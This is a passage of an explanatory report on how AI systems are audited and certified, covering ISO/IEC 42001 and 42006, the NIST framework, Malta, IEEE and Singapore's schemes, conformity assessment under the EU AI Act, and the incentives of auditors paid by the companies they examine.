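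An exploratory audit can look beyond the criteria a certifier checks. If a certifier had approved the products tested in *Gender Shades* for their overall accuracy, the certificate would have been true, but it might have made buyers less likely to look for the high error rates on darker-skinned women. Freiberger and Buchmann make a related criticism, that fairness audits that apply only mathematical definitions ignore how the company developed the system and often miss people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. A system can therefore pass such an audit and still be unfair.

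A scheme can include some exploration. Its criteria could require the vendor to commission an open-ended audit every year from people who didn't build the tool, publish the main findings and either fix each serious fault or explain why not. The certifier could check who the auditors were, what access they had and whether the vendor acted on their report, though it wouldn't judge whether they had found everything. ISO also advises scheme owners to review their schemes periodically and take complaints into account. If auditors found that several vendors' tools marked down carers, the owner could add a test for this, which every certified vendor would then have to pass.

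Audits and certification can therefore work together, but the process is slow. Auditors have to find the fault, the scheme's owner has to agree on a requirement and a way to measure it, and vendors need time to comply. A newspaper or university group that publishes the same finding can embarrass a vendor into fixing its product much sooner, as happened with face analysis, but it can't make the vendor's competitors run the same test.

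## What do existing AI standards and certificates attest?

Most AI certificates that large companies advertise cover how the company is managed, not how its products behave. Certifiers can approve an organisation's management, a product or a person. If the vendor of a hiring tool holds a management certificate, it has procedures for finding and handling risks such as bias. A product certificate would mean that a particular version of the tool meets stated requirements, and a personal certificate might mean only that one of the vendor's engineers passed an exam. An employer who reads that the vendor is "certified" can't tell which kind of certificate it has.

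### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard published in December 2023. ISO describes it as the first international standard of its kind, meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. According to the think tank CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

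These requirements follow the same order as in other management standards. Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) lists them as clauses 4 to 10, which begin with the organisation's context, leadership and planning. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Elevate Consult's *Final Audit Evidence Collection for ISO 42001 AIMS*. These measures cover subjects such as training data, effects on people, information for users, and suppliers. A company doesn't have to use all of them. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it left out the others.

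Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool decides that its main risk is recommending women less often than men. It chooses controls on data quality and testing, and sets an objective never to release a version with an impact ratio below 0.75. A competitor sets its limit at 0.90. Both can earn the same certificate, because the standard requires a company to assess and treat its risks but doesn't set a ratio.

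### How the audit runs

The audit follows the usual two stages and three-year cycle for management systems, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's note for its clients, adds that the first stage covers how the client assesses and treats risks, how it selected its controls, and how its system connects with activities outside the scope. At this stage, the hiring vendor's auditors might notice that the risk assessment omits a language model bought from another company.

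In the second stage, the auditors might choose several recent releases, ask for the test records and interview the engineer who approved each one. If a version went out with a ratio of 0.72 and nobody reacted, the vendor has broken its own rule, and the auditors should record a failure. If the ratio was 0.76, the vendor has kept the rule, although a release with a ratio that low may still do a lot of harm to female applicants.

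The auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls its risks require, and whether it has achieved its objectives, so checking that documents exist is not enough. These duties appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that the Indian accreditation body NABCB uses to assess certifiers. The auditors could therefore object if the vendor had no control on bias. But the client sets its own objectives, and the checklist notes that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

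### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

NABCB's checklist reproduces many of the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO published 42006 in July 2025 to supplement the general rules for certifying management systems, because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles AI (ISO, 2025).

Each auditor must have a university education or its equivalent, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They must also have 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

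These are modest demands for an audit of a frontier developer. The one year of AI experience could be a year spent on simple prediction software. The team leader normally needs experience from three 42001 audits, but until 2027 can substitute three information security audits. The official who makes the final decision needs only general knowledge if someone else with the full qualifications has reviewed the audit report.

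Certifiers can't advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and they can't carry out clients' internal audits, whatever the work is called. They can't outsource the certification audit. Each certifier must have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to the client's revenue, to cover its liability for breaching its own duties. This isn't product liability cover, so it wouldn't by itself compensate an applicant whom a certified vendor's tool had wrongly rejected.

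ISO/IEC 42006 also lets a client withhold material from auditors. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to share. If the certifier thinks it can't audit the management system adequately without this material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. Otherwise, the certifier can certify the company without seeing its code.

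### Who holds certificates in 2026

CEPA names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. However, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists certificates for information security and privacy but not 42001, which is also missing from OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. CEPA may have confused 42001 with a similar number, such as ISO/IEC 27001, which OpenAI holds, or OpenAI may have gained the certificate after July.

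Nobody seems to publish a reliable total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), ISO's survey for 2024 counted about 1.47 million certificates for quality management and 97,000 for information security, but 42001 was not among the 16 standards it covered. The supply of certifiers is growing. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) had accreditation for 42001 from American, British and Dutch bodies by March 2026.

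Microsoft requires ISO 42001 certification from certain suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), lists ISO 42001 as a European standard, but it isn't interchangeable with the standards written to support the EU's AI Act.

The audit results that companies announce are very good. AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, found no failures and suggested no improvements. These announcements are weak evidence about certified companies in general. Certifiers must keep their findings confidential unless the client agrees or a law requires disclosure, so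 the public mostly hears about audits companies want to publicise.

### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman, an accredited American certifier, had certified its AI management system. The company said the certification confirmed that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and reduce risks. The framework includes policies for ethical and secure development, testing and monitoring "to verify systems behave as intended", information for users, and defined responsibilities.

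The announcement doesn't name a model or give a test result. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard and gives a date but doesn't state the certificate's scope. Anthropic publishes the certificate on its website, and anyone can ask the certifier for the certificate's scope, with rare exceptions for reasons such as security.

A bank might want to know whether one of Anthropic's Claude models would help a customer commit fraud if the request were disguised as fiction. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had a process for assessing risks and that the process worked in the cases the auditors sampled. The bank would need other evidence to judge how often this model would help, or whether Anthropic's limit for such failures was sensible.

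The model might not have existed during the audit. Anthropic has released many models since January 2025, and a new model doesn't end a management certificate. Certified companies must promptly report major changes to their management system and processes. Unlike the holder of a product certificate, a developer that trains a much more capable model under the same procedures may have nothing to report.

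AWS describes its scope more precisely. In November 2024, its certificate covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock lets customers build applications on models from several developers, but AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* warns that customers don't become certified by association, so a vendor that builds its hiring tool on Bedrock can't claim the certificate. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* similarly lists the company's AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. A list of products shows which parts of the business the auditors considered, but it can also make a management-system certificate look like a product certificate.

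The rules are meant to prevent this confusion. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must state that it doesn't authorise labelling products, processes or services. Certified companies also may not put the certifier's mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one. The AWS and Anthropic certificates were first issued before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, but the general rules for management certificates already banned such claims.

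### Why the NIST framework isn't a certification standard

American companies often say that they follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern (set up policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001.

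NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. Organisations can choose the parts that suit them. The framework suggests that they evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. A vendor could follow this advice, record an impact ratio of 0.60 for its hiring tool and release the tool anyway.

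A private auditor could turn the NIST framework into a list of criteria and issue a certificate, but would have to decide which outcomes were compulsory and what evidence was enough. Another auditor might decide differently. A buyer who reads that a vendor is "NIST-aligned" should therefore ask who checked this and against which criteria, because often the vendor has assessed itself.

Companies still have good reasons to mention the framework, because it gives them a shared vocabulary for answering customers' questions and can help them in court. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some companies a defence if they discover their own violations through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

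### Malta's certificate for AI systems

Malta's scheme examined particular systems, including their code. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. The chairperson, chief executive and chief regulatory officer of the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which ran the scheme, co-wrote the paper, as did two people from KPMG in Malta.

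An applicant first wrote a "blueprint" describing the system's purpose, design, AI techniques, limits and safety measures. After a background check, the applicant appointed an outside auditor whom the authority had approved. The auditor compared the code with the blueprint and reported to the authority, which decided whether to issue the certificate. The scheme also had 63 controls based on principles such as fairness and human autonomy, though applicants could leave out any that they showed didn't apply.

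A Type 1 audit, normally the first, examined whether the system functioned correctly. A Type 2 audit, used for renewal, also examined live data and operations over a period. The certificate had to be renewed every two years, and any material change to the system required a follow-up audit. For the hiring tool, a Type 1 audit could check the January version before launch. After the March retraining, the vendor would need a follow-up audit if the authority considered the change material. A later Type 2 audit could use logs of the tool's decisions to see how it had treated real applicants.

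Two other requirements gave the certificate more force than a management certificate. The applicant had to appoint a technical administrator who could stop the system or restore an earlier version if the authority or a court demanded it. The applicant also had to describe the system in plain English, and that description was legally binding even if the software behaved differently. A vendor that promised its system would ignore people's sex could therefore be held to that promise.

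The audit still depended heavily on what the applicant had promised. The code for a tool that was accurate only 70% of the time could match the blueprint perfectly, as long as the blueprint gave that figure. The authority had designed its own criteria because its officers thought the international standards of the time had no comprehensive AI controls and no defined roles for continuous monitoring. ISO/IEC 42001 has since supplied the controls, but they cover how an organization manages AI, not individual systems.

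Strict criteria may partly explain why Cihon and colleagues found no applicants in 2021, but a lack of demand is at least as likely a reason. Organizations did use the authority's audits of other technology when required to. Malta's financial regulator made them compulsory for cryptocurrency businesses, and the country's health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app.

### IEEE and Singapore

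In 2021, Cihon and colleagues reported that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, planned a quality mark for developers who followed a checklist. The IEEE hadn't decided whether an auditor would verify developers' applications. The researchers recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias, since a system can do well on one and badly on another.

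The programme became IEEE CertifAIEd. It has separate sets of criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and trained assessors apply them to a product in its intended use. The City of Vienna was an early certificate holder. IEEE also offers a certificate for professionals, so "IEEE certified" can refer to a product or to a person trained to assess one.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 to test AI systems, but it doesn't certify them. It consists of a testing framework and a free software toolkit, built around 11 principles. The software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other principles, the company answers questions about its processes. A company can run the toolkit on its own system and show the report to customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that a system is free of bias.

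The original toolkit was designed for conventional prediction models, and Singapore has since turned to generative AI. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, then opened a longer programme of similar work. The organisations had to decide what to test in their own applications, because a general test of the underlying model provides little evidence of whether, for example, a hospital's summaries omit a patient's allergy. This testing is closer to an external audit than the toolkit is, but its main purpose is to learn how to test, and participants don't receive a certificate.

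### Certificates linked to insurance

A newer approach ties certification to insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines an audit of the applicant's controls with technical tests of the agent. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every quarter. It can help the applicant get insurance against the agent's mistakes.

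Insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to care whether a certificate is accurate. Suppose an insurer covers 100 certified agents for $1 million each and charges $20,000 a year per policy. If 1% of the agents cause a full loss each year, the insurer collects $2 million and expects to pay out $1 million. If the tests are poor and the true rate is 3%, the expected payout is $3 million, and the insurer will want better tests. An ordinary certifier would bear such losses less directly.

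The incentive applies only to harms that lead to claims. A customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't will soon cost its owner money. A hiring agent that marks down people who took time off to care for a relative may never produce a claim, because those people don't know why they were rejected. An insurer can also protect itself by raising the price or excluding a risk, without making the agent safer. Claims data takes years to build up, so early premiums and tests rest largely on judgement.

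It also matters how many roles one organisation has. ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to others. Malta's authority wrote the criteria and made the decisions, while outside auditors collected the evidence. Cihon and colleagues worried more about a Danish label for IT security and data ethics, then in preparation, because one organisation funded by certification fees would set the criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits. An insurance-linked scheme has a similar problem if the company that promotes the standard also earns money from the policies, although large losses would at least hurt the company if it were too lenient.

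### Certificates for people

A certificate awarded to a person usually shows what they knew on the day of the exam. Finland's free online course *Elements of AI*, which more than 500,000 people had signed up for by 2021, awards one to anyone who completes at least 90% of the exercises and scores at least 50% on those attempted. The course teaches the public about AI and doesn't claim to qualify anyone to build or audit a hiring tool.

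Cihon and colleagues rate certificates for individuals lower than certificates for organisations, both for accuracy and for achieving their purpose. Methods for testing fairness and safety change quickly, so knowledge goes out of date. An exam also can't easily test whether someone will object when a manager wants to release a faulty product. Three of the 14 specialists Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed nevertheless suggested certifying individuals instead of processes. This would make more sense if the certificate required continuing education and could be withdrawn for misconduct, as with lawyers. According to the article *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, a new edition of the international standard for bodies that certify people came out on 31 March 2026 and is the first to address AI.

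### Why it is hard to write a standard for behaviour

Agreeing on a process is much easier than agreeing on a threshold. "Test each release for bias and record the results" is reasonable advice for a hiring tool, a cancer classifier or a chatbot. A minimum impact ratio of 0.8 makes sense only for the hiring tool, and experts disagree about it even there. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for every organisation that uses AI, so it could hardly include many thresholds.

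ISO/IEC (2025) explains in the introduction to 42006 that a product certification scheme can use a 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid repeating work. For example, a certifier could accept the vendor's management certificate and then test the hiring tool itself. This division of labour is sensible, but it requires a second standard that sets requirements for the product, and most uses of AI have no agreed standard of this kind.

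Fairness shows why. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 200 of the women have the required experience. The tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, which is 400 men and 160 women. It also recommends 100 unqualified men and 40 unqualified women. In each group, 80% of the recommended applicants are qualified, so a recommendation is equally reliable for men and women.

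But the tool has wrongly recommended 100 of the 500 unqualified men, or 20%, and only 40 of the 800 unqualified women, or 5%. An unqualified man is four times as likely as an unqualified woman to get an interview. This isn't a fault that better engineering could remove. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *r* is the share of qualified applicants the tool recommends, and *v* is the share of its recommendations that are correct, the share of unqualified applicants it recommends must be:

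*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *r*

With *r* and *v* equal for both groups, the result can be equal only if *p* is equal too, or if the tool makes no wrong recommendations (or no right ones). A standard that demanded equality on all three measures would therefore usually be impossible to meet. The people writing it would have to choose among the measures, which means deciding who should bear the errors, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. A management standard avoids this problem by requiring the company to make the choice and explain it.

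A test may also fail to measure what its name suggests. Language software represents words as lists of numbers, which can pick up prejudices from the training text. A vendor could adjust these numbers until words such as "engineer" were no closer to "man" than to "woman", and so pass a test for bias in the numbers. The vendor's hiring tool might still mark women down because it had learned to penalise career breaks or certain hobbies. Freiberger and Buchmann point out that unfairness can remain after developers have dealt with the bias they measured, and that discrimination can work through details that correlate with a protected characteristic. A certificate should therefore name the test, because "tested for bias" could refer to either the numbers or the tool's decisions.

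### Who writes the standards

Experts who draft international standards generally aren't paid by ISO or IEC. Their employers cover their time and travel, which a large technology company or consultancy can afford more easily than a charity, a trade union or a small vendor. The people who would be affected by a lenient fairness requirement are therefore likely to have few representatives among the drafters. ISO also charges 159 Swiss francs for a copy of the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006.

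Certification adds costs. CEPA expects large companies to cope with overlapping international and European standards, but small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Four of Freiberger and Buchmann's interviewees said that a fairness certificate shouldn't put small companies at a disadvantage. If it did, a large vendor might win a contract over a smaller one with a fairer tool.

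ISO and IEC reply that their members are national bodies, which take part through technical committees, and that other international organisations, including non-governmental ones, also contribute. Anyone can send comments to their national body. Each national body has one vote on a draft international standard, so no single country or company can impose its version. But a delegation can still consist mostly of people from industry, so these rules protect countries better than they protect the different interests within a country.

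Supporters also argue that prescriptive laws are slower and more rigid than standards. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that laws such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep up with the technology, while standards had given the company a structure for managing risk. Companies can adopt a voluntary standard without waiting for a parliament. But 42001 still took years to write, and it didn't take longer partly because it left each company to answer the hardest questions, about how an AI system should behave.

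## How does the EU AI Act decide whether a high-risk system may be sold?

The EU's AI Act is mandatory, unlike ISO/IEC 42001. A company must show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. But no authority issues a licence, and for most high-risk systems the company that built the system decides whether it meets the requirements. These rules were supposed to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

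The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring, policing and hiring. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The second is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, if safety depends on the AI and the product normally needs an outside assessment.

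### From legal requirement to CE mark

A high-risk system must have a risk management process, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions and human oversight. It must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figures.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail of the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and that European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, though an authority can still prove otherwise. Companies can also comply in other ways, but must then justify their methods themselves. If the standards are late or inadequate,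 the Commission can write "common specifications" that have the same effect.

Next, either the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) or a notified body carries out a conformity assessment. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to do these assessments. If the system passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration available to authorities for ten years. The provider then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, and, for most stand-alone systems, registers the system in an EU database. It can then sell the system throughout the EU.

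After that, national market surveillance authorities are supposed to catch mistakes. They can demand documents, test a system, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. A provider that fails to meet its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Who does the assessment

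Article 43 of the Act provides two main routes. Either the provider assesses its own system, which is called internal control, or a notified body examines the system's documentation and the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 43* and on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

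| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider can choose either route if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit, policing and migration | The provider |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, but the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements |
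| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires; the Commission must add AI requirements to that law by August 2028 |

A CE mark on a hiring tool therefore doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has examined it. Buyers can check whether a notified body took part, because its identification number must then follow the mark. Even official summaries can be misleading about this. *Notification*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that notified bodies must be involved if a system is high-risk, which is wrong for most stand-alone systems.

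### A face recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned fans, and data protection law allows the comparison. The Act calls this remote biometric identification because the software identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count because the phone only confirms that you are its owner.

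The company can assess the software itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. Otherwise it must apply to a notified body of its choice. If the software is for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or by EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Suppose the company's tests show that the software wrongly matches one in 10,000 lighter-skinned fans and one in 1,000 darker-skinned fans. In a crowd of 30,000 lighter-skinned and 10,000 darker-skinned fans, the darker-skinned fans would get about 10 of the 13 false alarms. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body can demand more tests and, where relevant, full access to the training and test data. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must run its own. But it can get access to the trained model only after all other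 reasonable means have proved insufficient. Casper and colleagues would give auditors this access from the start.

The notified body must then decide whether this level of accuracy is appropriate, and without a standard it has no agreed figure to apply. It issues a certificate if it approves the software and must explain why if it refuses. If the training data is at fault, the company must retrain the software before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the company's quality management system and can retest the software, though Annex VII doesn't specify how often.

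The Omnibus changes this procedure for some large technology companies. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, will be responsible for the outside assessment if the software is part of a very large online platform or search engine. With some exceptions, it will also be responsible if the same corporate group developed both the software and the general-purpose model it runs on. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies. The provider pays them directly but appears to lose its right to choose its assessor. The AI Office will also receive these providers' reports of serious incidents (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

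### A hiring tool

The vendor of the CV-scoring tool must use internal control whether or not any standards exist. It can also pay for an outside audit, but the audit has no formal role in the assessment. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The vendor checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then uses the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

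The people who built the tool can do all of this themselves. Unlike product certification, internal control doesn't require a separate person to make the final decision. No outsider has to see the documentation before the tool goes on sale, although authorities can ask for it later.

Suppose the vendor's tests show an impact ratio of 0.73 for women. The Act requires the vendor to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures against them, but it sets no minimum ratio. The vendor could decide it has done enough, sign the declaration and add the CE mark. An authority might disagree two years later, after the tool has scored thousands of applicants. New York's law is much narrower, but it would require an employer using the tool to publish the ratio.

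Missing standards therefore lead to more scrutiny of face recognition but not of hiring tools, because the stadium company has to go to a notified body while the hiring vendor interprets the law by itself.

A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk. The Act exempts systems for the listed uses if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can't qualify, so the exemption would rarely help the vendor of a CV-scoring tool. It might help a company whose software only files CVs by job title. The Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register exempt systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected the proposal and only simplified the registration.

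### Certificates and later changes

Under Article 44 of the Act, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a stand-alone system and up to five for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment. If a certified system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline. The provider can appeal the decision.

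The hiring vendor has no certificate that could expire, so it doesn't have to repeat the assessment after a fixed number of years. It must keep its declaration up to date, and an authority can order the tool off the market.

Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If retraining lowered the hiring tool's impact ratio from 0.90 to 0.73, the vendor would have to reassess the tool, provided that it hadn't planned for the change and the change affected compliance.

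If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial as long as the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The vendor might, for instance, plan for continuous learning as long as the ratio stays above 0.85. This resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, except that the FDA approves those plans and the hiring vendor approves its own.

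The stadium company must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the software needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The hiring vendor itself decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, does the new assessment.

An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for screening CVs also becomes a provider and has to assess the tool. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's developer must help by providing documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many developers will probably add this restriction to their terms.

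### The delay

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for postponing the rules: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August. They missed both dates, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

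In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the rules should start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that industry groups generally supported a delay, while the European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about it. The Commission estimated that the later start would save businesses €68 million to €204 million.

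Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Parliament approved the text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, even if the standards aren't ready by then.

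Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without assessing it, and might put off useful improvements to keep the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### How ready are the standards and the assessors?

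JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the AI standards. Its first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Research Service calls it a harmonised standard, but Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) points out that the Commission must take a further step after publication before providers can use a standard to demonstrate compliance. It isn't clear whether the Commission has taken that step.

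Even if it has, EN 18286 wouldn't be enough for the stadium company to assess its own software. The standard covers how the company manages its work, but the company would also need standards for the software's accuracy, data, logs and other legal requirements. Those standards were all still in development in October 2026.

The standards that matter most to the hiring vendor are among the slowest to be developed. In July, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation, but Danish Standards didn't expect the drafts on bias and data quality to reach that stage until September. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a late AI standard could skip the final vote if its consultation went well. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s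 Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The standard could therefore come into use with faults that reviewers have already identified.

Countries may also have designated few or no notified bodies under the Act. They have to specify which types of AI each body can assess, using a list of codes that the Omnibus only recently supplied. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. For now, notified bodies that already assess other regulated products can also assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This doesn't help the stadium company, whose software isn't part of such a product.

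### Is self-assessment enough?

In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities argued that outside assessment should be the general rule for high-risk AI. A vendor that assesses its own hiring tool has a reason to pass it, because it loses sales if the tool fails. A notified body, the Act's term for an outside assessor, might notice a weak test or a missing group of applicants.

EU legislators chose self-assessment for most stand-alone systems because, they wrote in the Act's preamble, existing certifiers had experience mainly in product safety. They called this appropriate at least in the initial phase. Requiring outside assessments could cause long delays if there were too few assessors. For example, if 2,000 tools each needed a year of one specialist's time and the EU had 200 qualified specialists, assessing them all would take ten years. Outside assessments would also add to small vendors'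 costs. Niestadt notes that the Commission originally estimated a company's maximum compliance costs at €10,000 and has since acknowledged that several of its cost estimates may have been too low.

Outside assessment can also fail, as the scandal over faulty French breast implants showed. But that is a better reason to improve notified bodies than to do without them.

Defenders of self-assessment also rely on enforcement after a product goes on sale. Authorities can concentrate on suspicious products instead of examining every one, and the threat of a fine should make vendors careful, but only if they think they might be caught. The maximum fine for a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million is €600,000. If an authority inspected one vendor in 100 each year and always imposed the maximum fine for violations, a vendor that broke the rules could expect to lose an average of €6,000 a year,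 probably less than a thorough assessment would cost. The authority could also take the tool off the market, which would be a stronger deterrent.

Enforcement has been slow to develop. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. In October 2026, the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

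The Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to hiring tools and other stand-alone systems without a new law, although Parliament or the Council can block the change. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. Inspections of a random sample would be better evidence of how well self-assessment has worked than complaints alone, which are a poor guide, as New York's experience showed. If authorities thoroughly examined 100 randomly chosen self-assessed hiring tools and found no serious breaches, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all such tools had one.

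## Can auditors paid by the companies they examine be trusted?

Laws in the EU, New York City and Illinois generally let companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor may therefore lose a customer by reporting a serious fault, and may win new ones through a reputation for leniency. X, for example, replaced its first platform auditor after that firm wrote a critical report.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $50,000 a year from each of its ten clients. One client's hiring tool fails the audit, and the client will leave if the firm reports this. An honest report would therefore cost the firm $50,000 a year. If the firm lies and is caught, it loses its licence and all ten clients, worth $500,000 a year. With a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost of lying is only $5,000. Lying is the more profitable choice until that chance reaches 10%.

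A firm with 100 such clients has more to lose, so a chance of discovery just over 1% is enough to deter it. The threat is least effective against a firm with a single client, which loses the same $50,000 whether the client leaves or a regulator revokes its licence. That firm gains nothing by being honest, even if discovery is certain. Specialists in frontier AI could easily be in this position because there are few developers to audit. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment, though it used free credits from OpenAI for its investigation there.

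Most auditors don't make this calculation, and many wouldn't lie at any price. But an auditor can also help a client without lying, by checking fewer records or accepting a convenient explanation.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year since 1996. Private firms do most of the audits. They visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams need a new certificate from the regulator every two years, a firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

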